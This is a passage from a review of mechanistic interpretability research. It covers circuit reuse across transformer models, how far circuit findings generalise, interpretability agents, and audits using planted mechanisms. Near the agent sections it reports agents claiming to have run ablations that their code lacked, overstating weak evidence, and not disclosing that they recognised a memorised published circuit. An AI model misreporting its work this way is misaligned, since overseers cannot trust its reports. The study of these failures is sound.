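In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used a more open search, patching backwards from the output of GPT-2 medium and ranking every attention head by its effect, whether or not it fitted a known type. They found the same indirect-object circuit as in GPT-2 small, with one notable difference. The most important head specifically lowered the logit of the repeated name, whereas its counterparts in the smaller model attended to all the names. They patched only heads, so they could not have found differences in the neuron blocks.

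They then gave the model a different task, in which a prompt describes, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy. But the repetition marks a name to avoid in the indirect-object task, while in the colour task it marks the object to look up, through three "content gatherer" heads. A detector would therefore report one mechanism if it looked for mover heads, but two if it looked for the heads that steer attention away from a name.

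GPT-2 medium chose the right colour 49.6 percent of the time. When Merullo and colleagues forced four heads from the indirect-object circuit to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. The mover heads then paid less attention to those colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This change in attention is more informative than the rise in accuracy, which is not very surprising because the researchers had supplied information about which colours were wrong.

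### A 70-billion-parameter model

Some behaviours exist only in large models, so researchers can't use a small model as a template for them. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 68 percent of the time. The 7-billion and 1-billion versions scored 26 and 25 percent, which is about chance.

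The team ranked every head and neuron block by its direct effect on the answer. The top 45 accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect, and patching them all together recovered most of the model's performance. The important heads attended directly to the letters. The team had thought the model might work much like an induction head, by attaching each letter to its answer's text, finding the right text and reading off the letter. The search could contradict this expectation because it didn't start from known head types.

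Lieberum and colleagues then proposed that these heads pick out "the Nth item in a list". They compressed the information that the heads use to match a letter into three dimensions, and this version worked as well as the full one for the labels A to D. With random capital letters as labels, it recovered only a third to half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the whole model did poorly and the heads did not seem to help. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the particular letters. Testing only A to D would not have shown that the description was incomplete.

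Chinchilla also has content gatherer heads, and Merullo and colleagues took the name from the study that described them there. This suggests that a kind of component can recur in very different models, although Merullo and colleagues judged the resemblance only qualitatively.

### New prompts

The published algorithm for the indirect-object task rules out the repeated name, so it should fail if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues had tested such prompts only on the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself by adding "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives Mary a drink, and then adding another sentence about Mary. The margin below is the correct name's logit minus the other name's.

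| Times the prompt names Mary | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit kept working and outperformed the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. The original prompts repeated only "John", so the circuit includes a route from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". The ablation therefore kept the second "Mary" from reaching those heads, and the circuit could suppress only "John". In the full model, both repetitions reach the heads, and several of the heads divide their attention about equally between them.

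The team then looked for circuits that matched the full model on the new prompts. These circuits used all 26 original heads and needed no new ones, and adding 10 connections for each extra "Mary" gave a faithfulness of about 0.77. This is evidence that the model reuses the same components, though the team started from the old circuit and nearly a quarter of the margin remains unexplained. The published algorithm fails on these prompts because it gives no rule for choosing between two repeated names. A pipeline that treated the circuit's accuracy as a test of the algorithm would still have reported success.

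Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested prompt changes more widely, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant. They checked whether the circuit for one variant also worked on the prompts of another variant of the same task.

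| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 for the eighth item. Others may have been small, because Rai and colleagues counted any drop larger than the sampling noise in their test prompts as a failure. They also didn't allow for noise in the circuit search, and EAP-IG can return quite different circuits when its settings change. The 86 one-way results are therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

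More varied prompts do not solve the problem if the search still returns a single circuit. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts in Llama, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. Yet the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two, with only 2 percent of its connections in neither, but readers could not have told this from its high scores.

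### Parts that match everywhere

Finding the same parts in many models is weak evidence for a template if those parts serve almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) searched for circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. At the level of heads and neuron blocks, the circuits were consistent across prompts for the same task. With EAP-IG, a median of 89 percent of the parts in a single prompt's circuit recurred in at least half the prompts for that task. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit.

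By contrast, ablating circuits made of individual neurons did much more damage to their own task than to others, but the median share of recurring neurons was only 4 percent. The search method also affected which circuits were found more than the task did. On a scale where 1 means identical, circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

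Given this overlap, a lab should check whether its template also "matches" on unrelated tasks. The overlap doesn't undo Merullo and colleagues' result, because much of it came from neuron blocks, which they did not compare.

Attention patterns need a similar check. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) took the head types from the GPT-2 small circuit and looked for heads with the same patterns in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which differ in architecture and training text. As the title indicates, a head with the expected pattern is not necessarily one that the task depends on. The measured behaviour can also differ between studies of the same model. GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object 57 percent of the time in this study and 99.3 percent in Wang and colleagues' work, presumably because the prompts or scoring differed.

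### What could two models have in common?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that researchers lack principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. It proposes five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond.

| Kind of correspondence | What the mechanisms share |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
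| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary, but thinks the others can strengthen a claim that two mechanisms are the same. Induction heads meet the first four, though Trott notes that researchers still dispute how directly these heads contribute to in-context learning. The list has no separate entry for the algorithm. Functional and relational correspondence come closest, but two heads could perform the same function and interact with the same components while using different algorithms.

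As a test case, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. The strongest such head in each model developed at nearly the same point in training, after about 2 billion tokens. The amount of training alone accounted for 95 percent of the variance in its strength. The layer where it appeared was much less predictable. In larger models these heads appeared earlier and became stronger, perhaps partly because larger models have more heads to pick the strongest from. Trott measured only attention and acknowledges that this can't establish what the heads contribute to predictions.

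Other recent work also finds that mechanisms are more alike across models in timing and general structure than in location. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how models work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. This ability developed similarly across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, but the layer with the key attention heads varied. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studied sentences in which a word such as "what" stands for something missing later in the sentence. In several sizes of Pythia and Gemma 3, one mechanism handled different sentences of this kind, but it was in earlier layers in models with more layers.

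*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of one model. The researchers examined the first seed most closely and could not explain the differences in the others. They acknowledge a tension between wanting to find universal structure and wanting to notice meaningful differences. The same tension arises in a template pipeline, where the first network is usually studied much more carefully than the rest.

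Trott also considers the objection that automation makes generalisation unnecessary, because software could soon find the circuits in each new model from scratch. One reply is that a theory of generalisation would explain what makes two models alike, which is part of what researchers want to know. The other is that automation would produce a huge number of separate findings, and researchers would need a vocabulary for comparing them. Both replies seem right, but the objection doesn't apply to a pipeline built on a template. Such a pipeline doesn't study each model from scratch, because its detector relies on the assumption that something carries over from the first one.

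### Stating the causal assumptions

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should spell out such assumptions. A claim should specify the exact quantity the study is meant to measure, the interventions the claim covers and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. To extend the claim, researchers also need to consider transportability, a term from causal inference for the conditions under which an effect measured in one setting holds in another.

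For the invented copying-head template, the lab might measure how much accuracy drops on average when it replaces one head's output with that head's output on another random list. This measurement would not distinguish between an explanation in which the head finds the largest number and one in which earlier layers tag it. To apply the result to networks trained on longer lists, the lab would have to assume that list length doesn't change where the network identifies the largest number. It could then test that assumption on a few of those networks.

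Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, researchers might call a circuit "the" mechanism after showing only that intervening on it changes the output. The figure is rough because the team judged each claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

One alternative is to judge interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks, rather than by whether an explanation is the only correct one. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. For example, Lieberum and colleagues' label "the Nth item" worked well for A to D but much less well for other letters.

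The causal approach also has a practical limit. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether transportability conditions can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. Similarly, a lab using a template can state which differences between models it assumes are harmless, but it has no established theory for checking that assumption, so it still has to analyse some of the target models without relying on the template.

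## Do AI agents that write and test explanations find more alternatives?

Analysing networks by hand without a template is slow, but AI agents can now do much of the work for a dollar or two per circuit. They propose explanations, run experiments and sometimes replace a wrong explanation with a better one. Hardly any studies have measured whether they consider a wider range of mechanisms than a researcher would, so this is much less clear.

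### How an interpretability agent works

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another network and uses the results to choose the next ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Tal Haklay and colleagues, describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. A researcher gives it 20 prompts for a task and one attention head or neuron block to explain. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. It can check where a head attends, patch activations between prompts, or use the logit lens, which treats a part's output as the model's final output and lists the words that output makes most likely. The agent finally reports one explanation and its evidence. Claude then groups the parts whose explanations describe the same function.

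In one run, the agent studied a name mover head in GPT-2 small. It saw that the head attended to the person who was not the giver, and wrote five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient after verbs of giving and that it picks the first person in a pair. The agent then tried other verbs, swapped the names and added a third person. These were sensible tests, but all five hypotheses were about what this head picks out, and none included the earlier heads that, according to the published account, steer it away from the repeated name.

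Hand-derived knowledge enters this process in several places:

- Researchers had already found the circuit, so the agent could not explain parts they had left out.
- The prompt told the agent to test whether a part carries information about meaning or position, and to finish with one hypothesis that covers most prompts. It also asked for exceptions, but a head that does two different jobs doesn't fit this format well.
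- The tools came with instructions on how to interpret their results.
- Claude's training data included published papers on some of the same circuits.
- The researchers graded the agent against human explanations.

### Grading against published explanations

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits from earlier papers. Two were for the indirect-object task, one in GPT-2 small and one in a Pythia model. The other four were for the Greater-Than task, acronym completion, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which item is in which box. Each circuit had between 8 and 64 parts, which the original researchers had sorted into two to seven roles.

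A second model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published roles for that circuit. An explanation counted as correct if the matched role was the one the original researchers had given that part of the circuit. GPT-5 could choose only from published roles, so this method could not identify a correct explanation that nobody had published. It was also lenient for circuits with few roles. The Greater-Than circuit had only two, so a random choice would be right half the time.

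The agent did fairly well, though it did not consistently match the human explanations. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per part, but a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and one attempt at an explanation did about as well. The score depended only on the final answer, not on whether the agent had ruled out alternatives, so the extra experiments may still have been useful.

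Some of the published answers were also doubtful. The Pythia paper called one head a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. In the box task, the original researchers had described 40 heads as fetching the right object, but one of these heads attended most to that object in only 2 percent of 500 examples. An agent that described such heads accurately could get a lower score.

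### Remembering the answer

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run experiments. Claude correctly listed the three name movers and several other groups of heads by layer and number, although it added two wrong heads to another group. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. During the analysis, however, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms, so someone reading only its reports could easily have missed that it had memorised much of the circuit.

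An agent can also guess well without remembering a paper. Claude said it did not know the published findings on the box task, but the algorithm it suggested was broadly similar to them.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the team mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

(1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

Accuracy on the indirect-object task barely changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once *α* exceeded 0.7, so memory alone does not explain the agent's performance. But a model that has memorized the published roles could still use its experiments only to match each head to one of those roles, which would be a template search with the template stored in memory.

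### Evaluation without a human answer

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues proposed scoring a grouping of heads by swapping the heads' weights. If two heads do the same job, the swap should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, the team separately swapped the weights that control where the heads attend and the weights that control what they copy, then averaged the resulting changes in output. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the grouping puts interchangeable heads together and keeps the others apart.

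| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's average | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Items in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

In three of the five tasks, the agent's best grouping scored higher than the published one, which the comparison with human answers could not have shown. The higher scores may partly be luck, since each is the best of 15 groupings. The scores also don't depend on what the agent wrote about each group, so they would be the same if every description were wrong.

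Testing a description's predictions would fill that gap. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), a general science benchmark for AI agents, tests a hypothesis's predictions under conditions the agent has not seen. It reports that agents still have substantial room for improvement.

### Agents tested on planted mechanisms

Researchers can avoid both memorised answers and doubtful human explanations by using planted mechanisms, which are known computations built or trained into a network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers with planted mechanisms, with 163 parts to explain. It left out the indirect-object task because models might remember it.

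Their agent, HyVE, studies one part at a time. It first observes the part's activity, then proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE adds it to a list of failures and proposes another. After three failures, it keeps the latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation. After studying all the parts, it assigns each one to one of five general roles, such as detecting a property or combining signals, and describes the whole task. HyVE doesn't see the list of roles until then, so the list can't shape its hypotheses.

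| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts given the right general role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Whole tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans, from 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

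Always choosing the most common role would be right 44 percent of the time, so the result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The more specific descriptions were noticeably weaker. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half its code failed, often because of simple programming mistakes. Better tools or newer models could probably fix many of these mistakes.

Tests that can't separate rival explanations are a more serious problem for confirmation risk. One small network outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its heads computes this share by attending equally to all the earlier tokens and averaging a signal that marks the x's. An agent correctly said that the head computes the share, but wrongly said that it attends mostly to the x's. One proposed test was to replace the head's output with an average and see whether the network's answers got worse, but they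 should get worse under either explanation.

When Khan and colleagues also removed the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They then compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Both described 77 percent of the tasks correctly, although HyVE was better at explaining individual parts. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the mechanism.

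An agent can often predict a network's behaviour without looking inside it. This may help explain why Barez and colleagues report no clear gains from giving interpretability agents current mechanistic tools.

### When a refuted hypothesis helps

HyVE also explained ten parts of a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct, while Gemini had one correct and seven wrong. Gemini's descriptions often relied on the assumption that a part helped produce the answer if the logit lens showed the answer in that part's output.

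One of these parts was a backup head. Claude saw that the head attended to the third number and guessed that it was the main route for that number. But ablating the head did not reduce accuracy, so HyVE rejected this hypothesis. Claude next proposed that the head takes over when two other heads are missing, and this hypothesis passed its test. In the researchers' own tests, accuracy was 41 percent with those two heads removed and 12 percent with the backup head removed as well.

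HyVE prompts the model to base each new hypothesis on its earlier observation, with the instruction "Do not contradict observed evidence." This worked well here because the first hypothesis was wrong about the head's importance but right about what it attended to, so Claude could keep the observation instead of starting again.

The rule could also narrow the search. After a refutation, HyVE proposes a new hypothesis without making new observations. It works from its own written summary of the earlier observations. For example, an agent studying the copying-head network might write that a head "selects the largest number" when earlier layers have already tagged that number. The agent would then have recorded an interpretation as an observation. It could go on to propose three different hypotheses in a row about how the head selects the number without questioning whether it does.

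Nobody has separately tested the rule that every hypothesis must fit the observations. Removing the whole observation stage reduced the share of correct task descriptions by 2 to 18 percentage points, which shows that observations help but not that the rule does. In a sample of 17 parts, 94 percent of hypotheses from each of the three stronger models fully fitted the observations. These models' descriptions were still often wrong or incomplete, so fitting the observations is not enough. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the raw measurements fixed but let the agent observe again after a failure.

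Another option is to consider several hypotheses at once. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that does this for learned features. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. If hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, it reports them all. For example, one feature fitted both "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research.

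The agent compared a one-shot explanation with up to four revisions. A revision ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if five equally good explanations were ranked at random, one of the four revisions would come first 80 percent of the time. The revisions can also be very similar. For one feature, all four corrected the original label, which did not mention French, but they were all variations on informal French in discussions of technology.

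### Agents that check other agents

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an agent built on Claude Code that checks finished research by reading the report and running the code. It checks coherence (whether the methods and results support the claims), reproducibility (whether a fresh run gives the same results) and generalisability (whether the findings hold for new inputs, models or related tasks).

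The team tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Agents did 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten attempting open questions, and people did the other ten. Over 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 percent had at least one coherence failure. Some failures were minor, such as repetitive code, but others affected the conclusions. In one replication of the indirect-object circuit, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit's score was −4.2 percent of the full model's. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random parts.

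MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found, plus 51 that they missed. Human raters scored its judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but the raters were three of the paper's authors, and only one person assessed each project. When MechEvalAgent did not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80 percent to about 45 percent. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Chenhao Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none.

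These checks can reveal that an agent never ran its test, or that the result contradicts its conclusion. They don't require anyone to propose a rival mechanism, so a reproducible project could pass with an incomplete explanation. Testing generalisation could expose some of these cases, but the evaluator sometimes did so superficially. It might check only whether early layers played a similar role in another model, which the human experts thought was too little. Tan notes that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

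Newer agents still have trouble establishing what causes a behaviour. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, could search 131,072 learned features for the one that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 92.9 for choosing features that responded only to the concept, close to the experts' 98.9. But when the researchers amplified the chosen features to push the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. The agents often misread their measurements, even when they had designed good comparisons.

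### How reliable are explanation scores?

An agent that compares many explanations needs a reliable way to score them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual scores for explanations of learned features in two language models. One score, simulation, compares a feature's real activations with those a model predicts from the feature's description. Another, detection, asks the model to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

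The team compared the effect of changing the type of sparse autoencoder with the combined effect of changing the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanation and the wording. The combined effect was larger on all four scores they studied. For simulation scores in the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent.

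They also measured reliability, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If scores have a variance of 1 between features and a variance of 3 between draws for the same feature, reliability is 1/(1+3), or 0.25. The team treated anything below 0.5 as poor. Across different random draws, reliability ranged from about −0.08 to 0.35, depending on the model and the score. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is almost no stable difference between features. Rewording an explanation affected simulation scores much less, with a reliability of 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other.

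Average scores looked fairly steady, which hid these changes. For most scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. An agent that keeps its highest-scoring explanation may therefore be keeping one that scored well by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws before trusting a comparison. They used one scoring model and studied one layer in each language model, so the figures may differ for other scoring models or layers. They also didn't test explanations of whole circuits.

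### Many hypotheses from one model

The best argument for using agents is that they are fast and inexpensive. Running HyVE on all 84 circuits cost about $148 with Claude and $34 with Gemini. MechEvalAgent usually checked an agent's project in under half an hour, while human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project. A lab could use agents to test dozens of rival explanations that a researcher wouldn't have time to test.

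The benefit of running several agents depends on how much they differ. If a single run has a 30 percent chance of proposing the right rival explanation, ten independent runs have a 97 percent chance of finding it. But if copies of one model all propose it in 30 percent of cases and all miss it in the rest, ten runs are no better than one. Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. Haklay and colleagues found that results varied substantially from run to run, but ten differently worded answers can still rest on the same assumption.

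None of these studies measured how often copies of a model miss the same mechanism. There is some evidence that different models make different mistakes. In the Llama addition circuit, Claude was right about eight of the ten parts and Gemini was wrong about seven, so Claude was right about at least five that Gemini got wrong. Comparing their answers would have exposed those disagreements. But both models worked with the same circuit, tools and instructions, which could still lead them to miss the same mechanisms.

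Most of the studies also provide little information about the range of hypotheses. Haklay and colleagues asked for several hypotheses per round and counted rounds and tool calls, but did not measure how much the hypotheses differed. Khan and colleagues counted how many attempts HyVE needed before a hypothesis passed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando came closer to measuring this range by checking whether the leading hypotheses differed in meaning, but did not measure how widely the agent had searched.

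*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to measure the range of an agent's hypotheses. Its agent proposes hypotheses using a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. As the number of hypotheses grew, the knowledge in them was less diverse without the database than with it. Published work can therefore broaden an agent's ideas as well as supply it with a ready-made answer. But the team measured this in only one area of research. They also measured diversity across a research topic, not among rival explanations for one network, so an agent could propose varied projects and still test only one mechanism in each.

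## How can an audit find mechanisms a pipeline cannot see?

A lab can't list every mechanism that its template leaves out, but it can estimate how many networks its pipeline has misjudged. The necessary checks form a six-step audit, and researchers have tried most of them separately. Suppose the lab with the copying-head template has scaled up its search. It trained 1,250 networks to find the largest of four numbers, dropped 250 for low accuracy, and ran its detector on the other 1,000. The detector accepted 800 and rejected 200.

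### Count what the filters removed

The audit starts with the lab's records of how many networks and inputs entered and left each filter. Here, the detector accepted 80 percent of the networks it tested but only 64 percent of all those the lab trained. Filters can exclude a much larger share, as in Zhong and colleagues' study, where the circularity filter removed about two thirds of the accurate one-layer networks.

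Filters on inputs are easier to miss. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on four language models and six tasks. It includes only the 12 of 24 model-task combinations in which the model does the task well. The part on finding particular variables, such as the carried 1 in addition, also excludes every example where the model got the original input or any altered version wrong. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, each example has three altered versions, and mistakes are independent, this rule removes about a third of the examples (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34).

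Filtering inputs can hide a second mechanism that causes the mistakes, as can filtering networks by accuracy. Counting the dropped networks shows how much the conclusion leaves out but not what they do, so the lab should also inspect a few by hand.

### Run the detector on known mechanisms

The lab next runs its detector on networks whose workings it already knows, though such networks are hard to get. Some should have the template's mechanism, some rival mechanisms, and some neither, as negative controls.

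*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs written in a language called RASP into transformer weights. RASP has two kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately, as a block of neurons does. The other selects positions by comparing pairs of values and averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does. The compiler works out which values each instruction can produce, builds a neuron block or a head for it, and arranges these in layers. It gives each variable its own place in the residual stream so that variables don't interfere with each other.

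In one example program, which sorts a list, early layers count how many numbers are smaller than each number to find its place in the sorted list, and a later head moves it there. The lab could adapt this into an alternative to its own template. Early layers would count how many numbers are larger than each number and tag the one with a count of zero, and the last head would copy the tagged number. The template's own mechanism is harder to write in RASP, because a selector compares only two positions and no single comparison shows that a number is the largest of four. A trained head can find the largest by giving more attention to larger numbers, so the lab would have to set those weights by some means other than RASP.

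Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to carry out compiled programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the new network, and training rewarded three things:

1. The network gives the right answers.
2. Swapping activations in an assigned part has the same effect on the output as making the equivalent swap in the program.
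3. Swapping activations in an unassigned part doesn't change the output.

The third requirement was new. Without it, networks passed the second test while their unassigned parts still affected the answer, so the planted mechanism wasn't the whole mechanism. Of the collection's 86 networks, one has a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit and the rest come from compiled programs. Khan and colleagues tested their agents on 84 of them.

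This training often fails. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, only 8 of the resulting networks passed the paper's check. A lab may therefore be unable to build the rival it most wants to test.

An audit also needs several mechanisms for the same task, which most of these networks don't provide. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* comes closest to providing them, with six hand-written programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. There are 100 trained variants of each program, so 600 networks do the same task in known and different ways, all with at least 96 percent accuracy.

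Suppose the copying-head lab builds 50 networks of each of five kinds and gets these results:

| Planted network | Should it pass? | Passed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One head finds the largest number and copies it | Yes | 48 |
| Earlier layers tag the largest number and a head copies it | No | 46 |
| Two heads each copy from half of the list | Yes | 3 |
| Trained to output the smallest number | No | 1 |
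| Random weights | No | 0 |

The second row shows that the detector can't distinguish the template from its most obvious alternative, and the third shows that it counts one mechanism as two. A lab that ran only negative controls would have stopped at the last two rows, which look excellent. The lab can either add a test of the earlier layers or claim only that a head copies the largest number.

Negative controls are still worth running. Wu and colleagues showed that a whole set of interventions was uninformative by testing them on networks for addition modulo 53, which can't use exact cosets. But a set of planted networks can't include a rival mechanism that nobody has thought of.

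### Benchmarks with known answers

MIB includes one network built with a known indirect-object circuit. Each search method ranks the network's connections by importance. The method's score is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so Mueller and colleagues used a different measure for them. They built circuits of many sizes from each ranking and measured how far faithfulness was from 1 on average. A score of 0 is best. The table shows some of the results for the indirect-object task.

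| Search method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A method can score almost perfectly on faithfulness in one network and fail to find the mechanism planted in another. Exact patching had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 small, but it did worse than a random ranking at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. The test used only one known circuit, so the order of the other methods could easily change.

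Later work has mostly improved the scores on ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported on an open competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Some slightly beat the earlier scores, but the published results don't include scores for any of the new methods on the known circuit. One method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own method with MAttr on all 12 combinations. The paper's method found circuits that matched the full models far more closely, but MAttr did better on a measure that rewards circuits for favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

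Tools can now score high on small built networks. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on known circuits and had it predict the circuits of 16 networks it hadn't seen. Its median score was 0.946, on the same scale as MIB's known-circuit score, although MIB used different networks. Such a tool has something like its own template, because it learned what circuits look like from programs that people wrote.

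Auditors can also use planted mechanisms to check whether their tests are reliable. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues found that zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the known one in 72 percent of comparisons, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were 61 percentage points less accurate on average.

These benchmarks all grade tools that look for important connections. They don't measure how often a template detector accepts a rival, so a lab can't use their scores in place of its own table.

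### Do built networks resemble trained ones?

Gupta and colleagues compared compiled networks, InterpBench networks and normally trained ones by running the ACDC search on each. They removed the parts ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured the remaining accuracy. In 11 randomly chosen cases, the InterpBench networks were closer in accuracy to the normally trained ones than the compiled networks were. In one task they examined, the InterpBench and normally trained networks also had a similar spread of weights.

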